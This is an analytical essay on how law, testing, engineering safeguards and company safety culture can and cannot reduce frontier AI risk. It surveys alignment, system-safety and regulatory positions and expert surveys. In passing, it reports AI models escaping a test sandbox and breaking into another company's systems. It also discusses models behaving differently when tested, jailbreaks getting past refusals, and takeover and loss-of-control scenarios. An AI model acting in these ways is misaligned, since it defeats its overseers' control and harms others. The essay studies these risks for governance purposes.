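# What regulation and technical measures can and cannot do about frontier AI risk

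## The measures available and the claim in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing essays, writing programs and operating a computer. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. Governments and AI companies try to contain the risks with laws, outside testing and engineering. Some researchers argue that these efforts will fall short unless the companies also change how they make decisions, how they treat warnings and who is held responsible for failures. This argument makes several claims, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

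### What the models can do and what could go wrong

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that leading systems answered International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level at the end of 2025. At the time, AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents now handle much longer tasks, and developers increasingly use AI to build AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during security tests in July, the company's models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. UN News (2026) reported that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week.

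Some harms come from misuse. A criminal or a state can use a model to find flaws in software and attack it, or to get help with a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon.

Loss of control is a different danger, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they had studied lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant skills. In July a scientific panel advising the United Nations wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," as quoted by Rudaw, a regional news outlet. Both statements can be true, because a system may be too weak to escape control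 while nobody can prove that its successor will be too weak as well.

Competition makes both dangers worse. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and much of the damage from a bad release falls on people who were never customers of either company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can lead all the companies to move faster than any of them thinks wise, because each controls only its own pace.

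### Four families of measure

Legislators can require a developer to test a model before release, report serious incidents, or pay for damage. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are early statutes in this area. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, divides the task into writing standards, letting regulators see what developers are doing, and imposing consequences on developers that ignore the standards. But major legislation takes years and models change from month to month, so legislators end up writing rules for systems that nobody has trained yet.

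The institutions that check on AI developers include regulators, the government AI institutes that several countries have set up to test models and do safety research, and outside evaluators. Outside evaluators are independent of the developer and test its models or review its safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for both testing models and reviewing practices, because an auditor who examines only the model will not learn whether the company's staff look for hidden faults before those faults cause an incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast evaluators, who can investigate and warn, with bank supervisors, who can escalate from a question to a warning to an order.

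Technical measures include anything engineers do to or around a model to reduce risk, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, isolating it, monitoring it and testing it. A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model from doing or enabling a specified harm. Every known safeguard sometimes fails, so companies stack several, a strategy called defence-in-depth. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, multiplying those probabilities suggests that all three will miss together only once in a thousand attacks. The calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a rushed release can weaken all three at once. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities in this way and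 then disregard the risk.

Organisational measures concern who makes decisions inside the company and what happens to people who object. A company can employ safety staff whose pay does not depend on the release going ahead. It can protect dissent, as Toyota did with the cord that lets any worker stop the production line without punishment. It can also make one named person responsible for each consequential decision.

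This last measure is meant to create accountability, which exists when an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The explanation is easier to arrange than the consequences. A written record shows who decided and who objected, but if the record can change nothing, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "the name is decoration". They also want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its outcome, because people judged only on outcomes learn to avoid hard cases. A surgeon, for example, can keep his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

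Safety culture is harder to define. The term came into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, says there is still no universal definition. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safety Culture* calls it an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety, as an overriding priority, the attention it warrants. In practice, it is the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats warnings, dissent and delay. Attitudes are only part of this. The 1991 IAEA report on the subject covers resources, management structures, and rewards and sanctions before individuals' responses.

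Kroll and colleagues think a company cannot adopt a safety culture the way it adopts a tool. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed. A chief executive can create an independent safety team within a week, but the company will take longer to develop the habit of listening to that team when it is inconvenient. That habit depends on the company having agreed beforehand to accept a short-term loss when someone raises a serious concern.

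### One model from training to release

A hypothetical company is about to train a model that, if nobody intervenes, could guide a person with little training through the hard steps of making a pathogen, and could also work as an agent for long stretches.

The earliest chance to prevent the weapons harm comes before training, when engineers can remove certain biological texts from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A law might require the company to notify a regulator once the training run passes some amount of computing power. Unless a law requires the filtering itself, it happens only if a manager accepts the cost and perhaps a model that is less useful to medical customers.

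During training, engineers keep the model in a sandbox, an environment with no route to the outside world, and log what it does. If an engineer sees network traffic that should not exist, the logging has worked. Her response then depends on whether she can halt the run herself or can only file a report, and on what happened to the last person who filed one. An outside evaluator with access to the same logs might catch the problem if she does not act on it.

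The company next runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, and an outside evaluator may repeat them. This stage can fail in two ways. The tests may miss the danger, for instance because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently (evaluation awareness). Or the tests may find the danger and the company may explain the result away. Better organisation does not fix the first problem, because even a conscientious company will release the model in good faith if its tests miss the danger. Better tests help little with the second if managers have already decided to release the model.

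When deciding whether to release a model, the company consults its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Entries typically take an if-then form. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices create a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The company may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. All four families of measures can apply at this stage. Writing a safety case can expose a missing safeguard, an internal critic can attack the argument, a regulator can demand to read it, and a statute can forbid release without it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, however, that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and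 that earlier ones, such as which incidents to class as minor, may have made the release inevitable.

After release, the company can block dangerous answers, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. The law can require it to report incidents, and courts can hold it liable for harm. Fewer of these measures work if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. The remaining measures are mostly taken by others, such as prosecuting people who misuse the model or controlling the sale of laboratory materials.

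Most of the technical measures described here worked only because a person chose to use them, paid for them or acted on their results. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction between technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor or stop the system, and institutional control, which is whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Institutional control also depends on technical control, because a person with full authority to stop a system can do little if it has no working off switch.

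### Three claims that get run together

People who say that AI safety "needs more than regulation and technical fixes" may mean any of the following:

1. Law and technical measures are insufficient on their own.
2. Organisational change is necessary.
3. Organisational change could replace law.

The claim that these measures are insufficient is the easiest to accept, but it is trivially true if "sufficient" means eliminating all risk. Bengio and colleagues find that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, and Kroll and colleagues say that their own remedies can reduce risk but never "solve" it. The claim is informative only if someone specifies a tolerable level of risk and asks whether law and engineering can achieve it.

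Even if current regulation and technical measures are insufficient, organisational change within developers may not be necessary, because tougher law, a better science of testing, or people outside the developers might close the gap. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute is as critical of model testing as anything in this literature. It includes companies' internal processes among the places to intervene, but much of its remedy is to rely less on developers and bring in outsiders with relevant expertise. The case for necessity would be stronger if there were examples of sound rules and sound engineering failing because an organisation ignored its own warnings, and if no industry had become safe without this kind of organisational change. Even a necessary measure may still fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues derive their proposals from practices such as bank supervision and find support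 for them in theories of accountability and regulation, but admit that none of those theories establishes that the proposals will succeed.

Few of the people who press hardest for organisational change accept the replacement claim. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "A contract is how it starts. A law is how it lasts." Kroll and colleagues argue that a company may bind itself where safety serves its own business, as with preventing downtime, but that others have to bind it where safety conflicts with its interests. Wheeler (2026) agrees in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Self-regulation, in which an industry or company sets and enforces its own rules, does have some merit. Companies know their systems best, they can move faster than a legislature, and an industry that fears losing public trust has a motive to police itself. These are decent reasons to give companies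 a large part in managing risk, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether they have managed it well.

The contrast between law and organisation is blurred because law can require organisational change. A statute can protect whistleblowers or require a company to assign responsibility for a risk. But a firm may respond with what *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, calls "symbolic compliance", adopting the committees and the paperwork while its practices stay the same. The review recommends that regulators focus less on exhaustive reporting and more on who inside the firm has the authority to decide. It also reports that companies sometimes change their behaviour merely because they expect regulation, a benefit of law that a count of fines would miss.

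So the same evidence can bear differently on each claim. For example, an accident in which managers overruled their engineers while complying with every rule in force supports the insufficiency claim. It also lends some support to the necessity claim, though a stricter rule might have prevented the accident too. It counts against the replacement claim because it shows how those managers behaved when the choice was theirs.

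### Kinds of evidence and their weak points

Argument and expert opinion are plentiful and are useful for finding mechanisms that nobody had considered. But they cannot show how often a mechanism operates, and many of the best-informed experts work for the companies in question. Formal theory is stricter. It establishes what follows from assumptions about, for example, a developer's incentives under a liability rule, but its conclusions are reliable only to the extent that actual developers fit those assumptions.

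Tests of AI systems provide direct evidence, and other researchers can often repeat them. But results from before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Tests also become outdated within months, and they reveal almost nothing about the company that made the model.

Histories of disasters in other industries show in detail how an engineer's warning got lost before it could affect a decision. But investigators study the failures, and they know the outcome when they start. A firm with the same bad habits and better luck never gets an inquiry. Statistics from regulated industries include the firms where nothing happened, but they leave cause and effect unclear. A good safety record may lead staff to give positive answers on a safety-culture questionnaire as easily as a good safety culture leads to a good record.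 Findings about hospitals or airlines also may not apply to AI companies.

Evidence about the AI companies themselves is more directly relevant, but there is less of it. The laws are recent, and the first thing they produce is documents, in which symbolic compliance can be hard to detect. Audits of company policies have a similar limit, because a low score may reflect either a careless company or a careful one that wrote a short document. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 12% for culture. The risk culture part of that score was 10%, because the only relevant thing in the policy was a plan to update the company's measures over time.

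Incident investigations cover real events at the relevant companies. But there are few of them, they include only incidents that somebody noticed, and the company under investigation often writes the account. Outside evaluators and staff can describe what no document records, such as whether a warning changed anything. However, they are self-selected and often bound by confidentiality terms, and a researcher who resigned in protest is more likely to speak publicly than a colleague who raised a concern and got a good answer.

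## Positions in the AI safety literature and what experts say in surveys

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes AI safety as a field with growing influence on policymakers but no consensus about which research topics belong to it. People who disagree about measures often have different harms in mind. Someone worried about criminals using chatbots will look for different remedies from someone worried about an AI system escaping its developers' control.

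### Solving alignment first

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that researchers are not on course to manage this in time. He writes that human science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that there will be no retries on the "first critical try". If engineers misalign a system capable enough to overpower them, he argues, they will not be able to correct the mistake.

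Yudkowsky draws an analogy with the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a mathematical function called the sigmoid to set how strongly each unit responds to its input. A simpler function, the ReLU, works better, but researchers took decades to find, check and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the first dangerous systems to arrive while alignment research is at a similarly early stage, before researchers have found and adopted the methods that work better.

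If Yudkowsky is right, no institution can make such a system safe. A regulator can forbid its release, but the system may be able to do damage without being released. Even managers with an excellent safety culture would stop in time only if someone could tell them that the model was misaligned. But by his own reasoning, if researchers mainly lack time, a law or treaty that gave them decades would make a large difference, and he now argues for one.

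In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger argues that alignment would not be enough either. He asks what would happen if everybody woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. Then he asks what would happen if only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, woke up a million times smarter. The first case resembles AI that faithfully serves each user, and the second resembles AI that faithfully serves its developer. In both cases the AI does what somebody wants, but the first may end in something like anarchy and the second in extreme concentration of power.

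### Rules for developers

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarise a 2023 white paper that made the early case for regulating frontier developers. They start with features of the technology that make ordinary oversight difficult. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users give a model new tools or train it further. Developers cannot reliably control what a model does, and users can get round its refusals with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Training a model also costs far more than running one, so if a model is stolen or openly released, many people who could never have built it can use it.

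Anderljung and his co-authors wanted a government to have safety standards, enough information to apply them, and the power to punish companies that break them. That power might include licensing. At a minimum, a developer would assess a model's dangerous capabilities, let outside experts check the assessment, use the results to decide on deployment, and reassess the model when new information arrives. They expected the rules to burden only a handful of companies, because training a frontier model was likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone.

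Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary measures such as certification would help but would probably not be enough without government intervention. They were less sure of the details, and did not know whether licensing was feasible, how to stop the industry from capturing its regulator, or how to avoid locking in bad standards. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, and they called the resulting suspicion of bias "healthy".

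### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the effort that companies and regulators put into making models themselves safe. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to the page. Only the page is malicious, and the model writes the email without being shown it, so the developer could prevent phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all.

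They make the same point about disinformation. A model that never states a falsehood would still be useful to a propagandist, who can ask it for accurate summaries of true news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They would judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do without it. They would also change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, because testers who ask whether anyone can misuse a model will always find that someone can. They would rather have testers build the most powerful attacks they can, to give defenders early warning. They doubt that developers will do this well, because a developer that discovers a serious attack it cannot prevent would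 have to admit to releasing the model anyway, while outsiders have less reason to avoid looking.

Critics replied that safety is sometimes a model property, because some precautions work best inside the model and others outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted part of this. They limit their argument mainly to misuse, and they accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children whatever the context. A correction to their essay also concedes that a blanket refusal can make sense when the model lacks context. A model asked for a nude image of an adult cannot determine whether the person consented, but they think refusing all such requests is a worthwhile trade, unlike refusing to write any emails. On this reasoning, where to put a safeguard depends on how many harmless requests it would block. A developer might well decide that refusing detailed help with dangerous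 pathogens is worth the inconvenience to some biologists.

In 2024 the essay rated the marginal risk of open models in automated vulnerability detection, the search for security flaws in software, as low. That estimate also looks weaker now. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had learned by itself to find and attack flaws that had gone unnoticed in popular software for almost twenty years, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A model that carries out an attack also sees far more of the context than one that writes a single email. The essay's call for early warning looks stronger than it did in 2024.

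### The system around the model

Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries have long held that safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and rules. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this view, known as system safety, to AI. It draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose first lesson is that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) illustrates both claims. Flying remains safe despite errors in weather models because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority because it is very accurate.

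System safety engineers look for hazards, which are states of a system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. One example is an AI agent having a route to the internet while it is being tested. Engineers can close the route without estimating the probability of every way the agent might misuse it.

They also ask whether the controller of a process, human or machine, has a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. An engineer who watches an agent's logs but cannot halt the run, for example, lacks the power to act. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes observation less reliable. Nobody understands the inner workings of large models well, so no frontier company has an accurate model of how its systems behave. In this scheme, Yudkowsky's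 worry is that the controller will lose the power to act before it understands the process.

Dobbe uses a fatal crash to show what a narrow investigation misses. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Most journalists focused on the driver. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively, and done too little about people's tendency to relax when a machine seems to be working. They traced these failures to an "inadequate safety culture". A better vision system might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber would still have been relying on a bored driver as the last defence.

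### A company that is able to stop

Some developers plan to reach powerful AI in small steps. They would use each model, under close supervision, to help make the next one safe, and would stop if the next one looked dangerous. Even if the engineering works, the company must be able to stop, and people who worry about organisational risk think this is harder than executives assume.

The warning signs may be subtle, so staff have to look for evidence that would ruin their own plans. Halting a project leaves a large team without work, and managers put off decisions that will make their staff fear for their jobs. Researchers who think the halt is foolish can take their knowledge to a rival. Engineers who have had to follow pointless safety procedures will find ways around useful ones. A regulator can require a review before each step, but a company can learn nothing from the review if nobody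 involved regards stopping as a real possibility. Safety habits also take years to build, while a new model may take months.

System safety supports part of this argument. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations under cost pressure drift predictably towards higher risk as their defences decay. A company needs audits, investigations and staff reports to notice this drift, but staff will not report problems if they expect punishment. Leveson's last lesson is that "blame is the enemy of safety", which is hard to reconcile with proposals to make one named person answer for each decision. Dobbe, following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, proposes deciding beforehand who will judge a failure and how, allowing appeals, and keeping the process separate from performance reviews.

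Sceptics of the organisational view suspect that it has the causes in the wrong order. Banks have elaborate risk departments largely because regulators insist on them, and a firm that faced no penalty might never have built one. If so, law produces good safety culture, and urging companies to develop one without legal pressure will achieve little. Settling this question requires evidence, and histories and statistics from other industries can help.

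### Competition and the case for a halt

Krueger thinks the problem is incentives. A low risk of human extinction is a common good, so everyone benefits from it but nobody has enough reason to provide it. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but the owner keeps the whole billion dollars. Krueger hopes he would turn the money down, but he expects humanity to die quickly if such systems exist. If developers deployed a million of them with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, which supports his expectation.

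Partial progress on alignment could increase the risk for a time. Krueger calls this stretch the "ditch of danger". Nobody deploys a badly aligned system, because it is useless, but a somewhat better one does valuable work while remaining untrustworthy, so its developer has a huge incentive to deploy it.

As AI improves, a company that keeps people in charge of each step also falls further behind rivals that do not, because people take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do, while an AI system may need milliseconds. For this reason, Krueger dislikes the common term "alignment tax", which suggests that a developer can make a single sacrifice and then have an aligned system.

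But competition cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor without commercial rivals, and NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when the space race had largely faded. Both had other reasons to hurry or to overlook a danger. Ending the AI race would relieve pressure on the companies but would not make them good at listening to warnings.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares go furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, will cause human extinction if anyone builds it with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If they are right, most other measures fail, because even a company with an exemplary safety culture would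 be building an AI that would kill everyone, and a national ban would leave other countries free to build one.

They want a treaty instead. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they predict that leaders who expected their own children to die would sincerely keep to one, but say it would still need monitoring and enforcement because some governments might not be convinced. The site also has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, offered as an illustration by people who say they are not policymakers. In November 2025, the *International Agreement* proposal said its design would work technically if governments adopted it at once. It also acknowledged that governments lacked the will to do so and that progress in AI, which has been very fast since then, would weaken the design.

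A review in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, calls the book's thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The *International Agreement* proposal addresses this doubt by noting that even the 10% risk of extinction estimated by some leading experts would be alarming. A 10% risk may justify a treaty, but it does not show that only a treaty would suffice, because at that level of risk a better training method or a well-enforced law might remove much of the danger.

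### The charge that the field is too technical

Several critics think the field has misdescribed its subject. In 2023, *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Companies were then reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The same year, the British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI and began hiring technical experts. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger responded with *A shrinking path to safety*, published by the Edinburgh Futures Institute, which gave examples of what narrow expertise had missed before. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and women died in crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, often missed dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin.

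Vallor and Luger also argue that technical experts have no special authority on some of the central questions. One of the government's stated aims was to keep AI aligned with "our values and intentions", and machine learning cannot determine whose values and intentions those are.

Dobbe finds the same narrowness in the first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025. Its glossary has no entry for "AI system". The closest entry, "system", covers models plus components such as filters and interfaces, but leaves out the people who use them. The glossary defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. People who accept these definitions will think of adding another filter before they think of training staff or banning the use. But Dobbe also notes that the report discusses competitive pressure and recommends system safety approaches, so the criticism is about emphasis.

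Safety engineers have given a more substantial reply. *Risk of What* supports extending AI safety beyond physical injury to psychological harm, but opposes including systemic harms as such. Engineers can list the ways a machine might injure someone and estimate how likely each is, but nobody knows how to do this for every undesirable effect on a society. A discipline responsible for all of those effects would lose the methods that make it useful. Vallor and Luger's own examples also show that engineering remains just as important when a problem has social causes, since part of the solution to crash-test dummies modelled on men is to build better dummies.

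### Where the positions conflict

Some of these positions could be true of the same model. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what training produces, Narayanan and Kapoor with what users do after release, and the writers on organisations with the decisions in between. A company could filter its training data, protect an engineer who objects to a release and help email providers block phishing without contradicting itself.

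These writers disagree about whether people will be able to learn from failure. Dobbe relies on audits, accident investigations and incident reports, which are useful only if people survive the failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that email filters became good over a couple of decades. Yudkowsky denies that people will be able to learn this way from the most dangerous systems. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and the company could study what had happened, so people can still learn from failures at the present level of capability. This is only weak evidence that they could do the same with systems much more capable than their overseers.

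Researchers also disagree about whether anyone should build general-purpose systems. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron", arguing that nobody can state a product's safety requirements without knowing what it is for. He suggests simpler systems for many safety-critical jobs. Anderljung and colleagues would let a company deploy a general-purpose model if its risk assessment allowed it. A government cannot fully satisfy both positions, but it could license general-purpose models and ban their use in safety-critical settings such as power stations.

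Writers also disagree about the value of one company's restraint. In Krueger's view, a careful company mostly loses business to careless ones, but the organisational writers think it may avoid an accident that would have harmed everybody and may show regulators what is feasible.

### Surveys of experts

Surveys show which measures experts favour, though not in this much detail. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent a survey to 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, and on average agreed with all of them. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use their models, and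 carry out red teaming.

With 51 respondents, 98% agreement means that all but one agreed. That is impressive, but agreement was easy to reach because respondents did not have to give up one measure to get another, or say how long a release should wait for the results. Their agreement that companies should do red teaming also doesn't show that red teaming works. Narayanan and Kapoor objected the following year that much red teaming was designed to answer the wrong question.

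Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to asking about effectiveness. They presented 27 measures to 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The three measures that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60% of the experts rated each of these effective in all four areas of risk the survey covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination. All three produce information, which reduces risk only if somebody then fixes the model, delays it or withdraws it.

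Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, helps explain why the positions are so far apart. Field found that respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people seek them out, and a single survey is not enough to determine which.

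The groups surveyed are small, and researchers who recruit people known for work on AI risk will tend to find concern about it. The answers also predate the escapes and break-ins of 2026. They are good evidence of what informed people would like companies to do, but not of how much safer that would make anyone.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures by the next day and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the agreement across companies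 "striking" (Fortune, 2026). According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing although all would prefer that everyone held back. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code.

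These signatories know things about the pace of work inside the companies that outsiders do not. They also feel the pressure they describe, so their statement is better evidence for Krueger's diagnosis than another essay by an academic. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The same people have an interest in that diagnosis, since blaming competition also lets an executive explain why he is not slowing down. Nobody has published how many employees read the statement and declined to sign, so we cannot tell from the signatures what share of staff agree. The signatories asked a government for tools that do not yet exist, to be used at some later date. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before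 the government gets involved, but the statement does not commit any company to doing so.

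## What theory says about rules, liability and testing

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to have tools for slowing AI development. Economists and legal scholars have studied the tools governments use to control dangerous industries for decades, and their models show where each one tends to fail. These models can prove that a rule fails if companies behave in a certain way, but someone still has to find out whether companies do behave that way.

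### What a regulator does not know

A company that trains an AI model knows more about it than any regulator does. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed one effect of such a gap in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his analysis, firms spend money on care to make accidents less likely, and they differ in how much harm an accident would do. Ideally, each firm would keep spending until another dollar of care prevented less than a dollar of expected harm, so the most dangerous firms would spend the most. But the regulator knows only how risks are spread across the industry, not how much harm each firm could do, so the best it can do is set one standard that suits the average firm. Under that standard, safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little.

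Firms in Shavell's model know how dangerous their activities are, but AI developers often don't. Even an official who could read all of a developer's documents would therefore not have enough information to judge the danger.

Waiting for better information also has drawbacks. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) apply the Collingridge dilemma to AI in *Both eyes open*. While a technology is new, a government can still change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is entrenched and changing course is difficult. Chatbots are probably entrenched already. The automation of AI research may not be, but governments also know less about it.

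### Choosing what triggers a rule

Legislators have tried to get around the information gap by regulating something they can measure. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. A late amendment added that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research had found models above this threshold to be especially dangerous. The bill's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to pick out the next generation of models.

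SB 1047's threshold for training compute became outdated almost at once. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Such a model performs better with more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers too many ordinary models, and a regulator with few technical staff has less time for each one.

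An agency could keep updating the threshold, but it would first have to define training compute. Developers now use models to generate training data, and the agency would have to decide whether that computing counts. It would also have to decide how to count runs that crash and restart. A developer might use a large, regulated model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a small model below the threshold. Each of these problems has several reasonable answers, and a company with a model near the threshold will prefer the answer that keeps the model below it.

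Instead of using a proxy, legislators could regulate any model that has a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking for the capability, since a developer that never finds it will not trigger the rule.

Entity-based regulation would apply to AI companies rather than to individual models. Sample wording for such a law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Officials can read accounts more easily than they can evaluate a training method, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. The law could also address risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such theft.

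A company could try to stay below the $1 billion trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to disregard such arrangements, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so the trick would be easy to spot. They admit that they lack "any very good answer" for a smaller company, some way behind the frontier, whose model can help somebody make a biological weapon. Their trigger also determines only which companies a law covers. Officials would still have to decide what those companies must do without the information they need.

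### Asking the companies

Officials who know they lack expertise go to the people who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that in AI, those people mostly work for large technology companies, which have their own interests. This raises the fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it, so lobbying for a good law does not count. In early 2024 they interviewed policy experts, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described companies steering which problems officials discuss, and in nine they described companies managing what officials know, for instance by withholding details of training data.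 A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to disputing a battle plan with the military using the military's own statistics.

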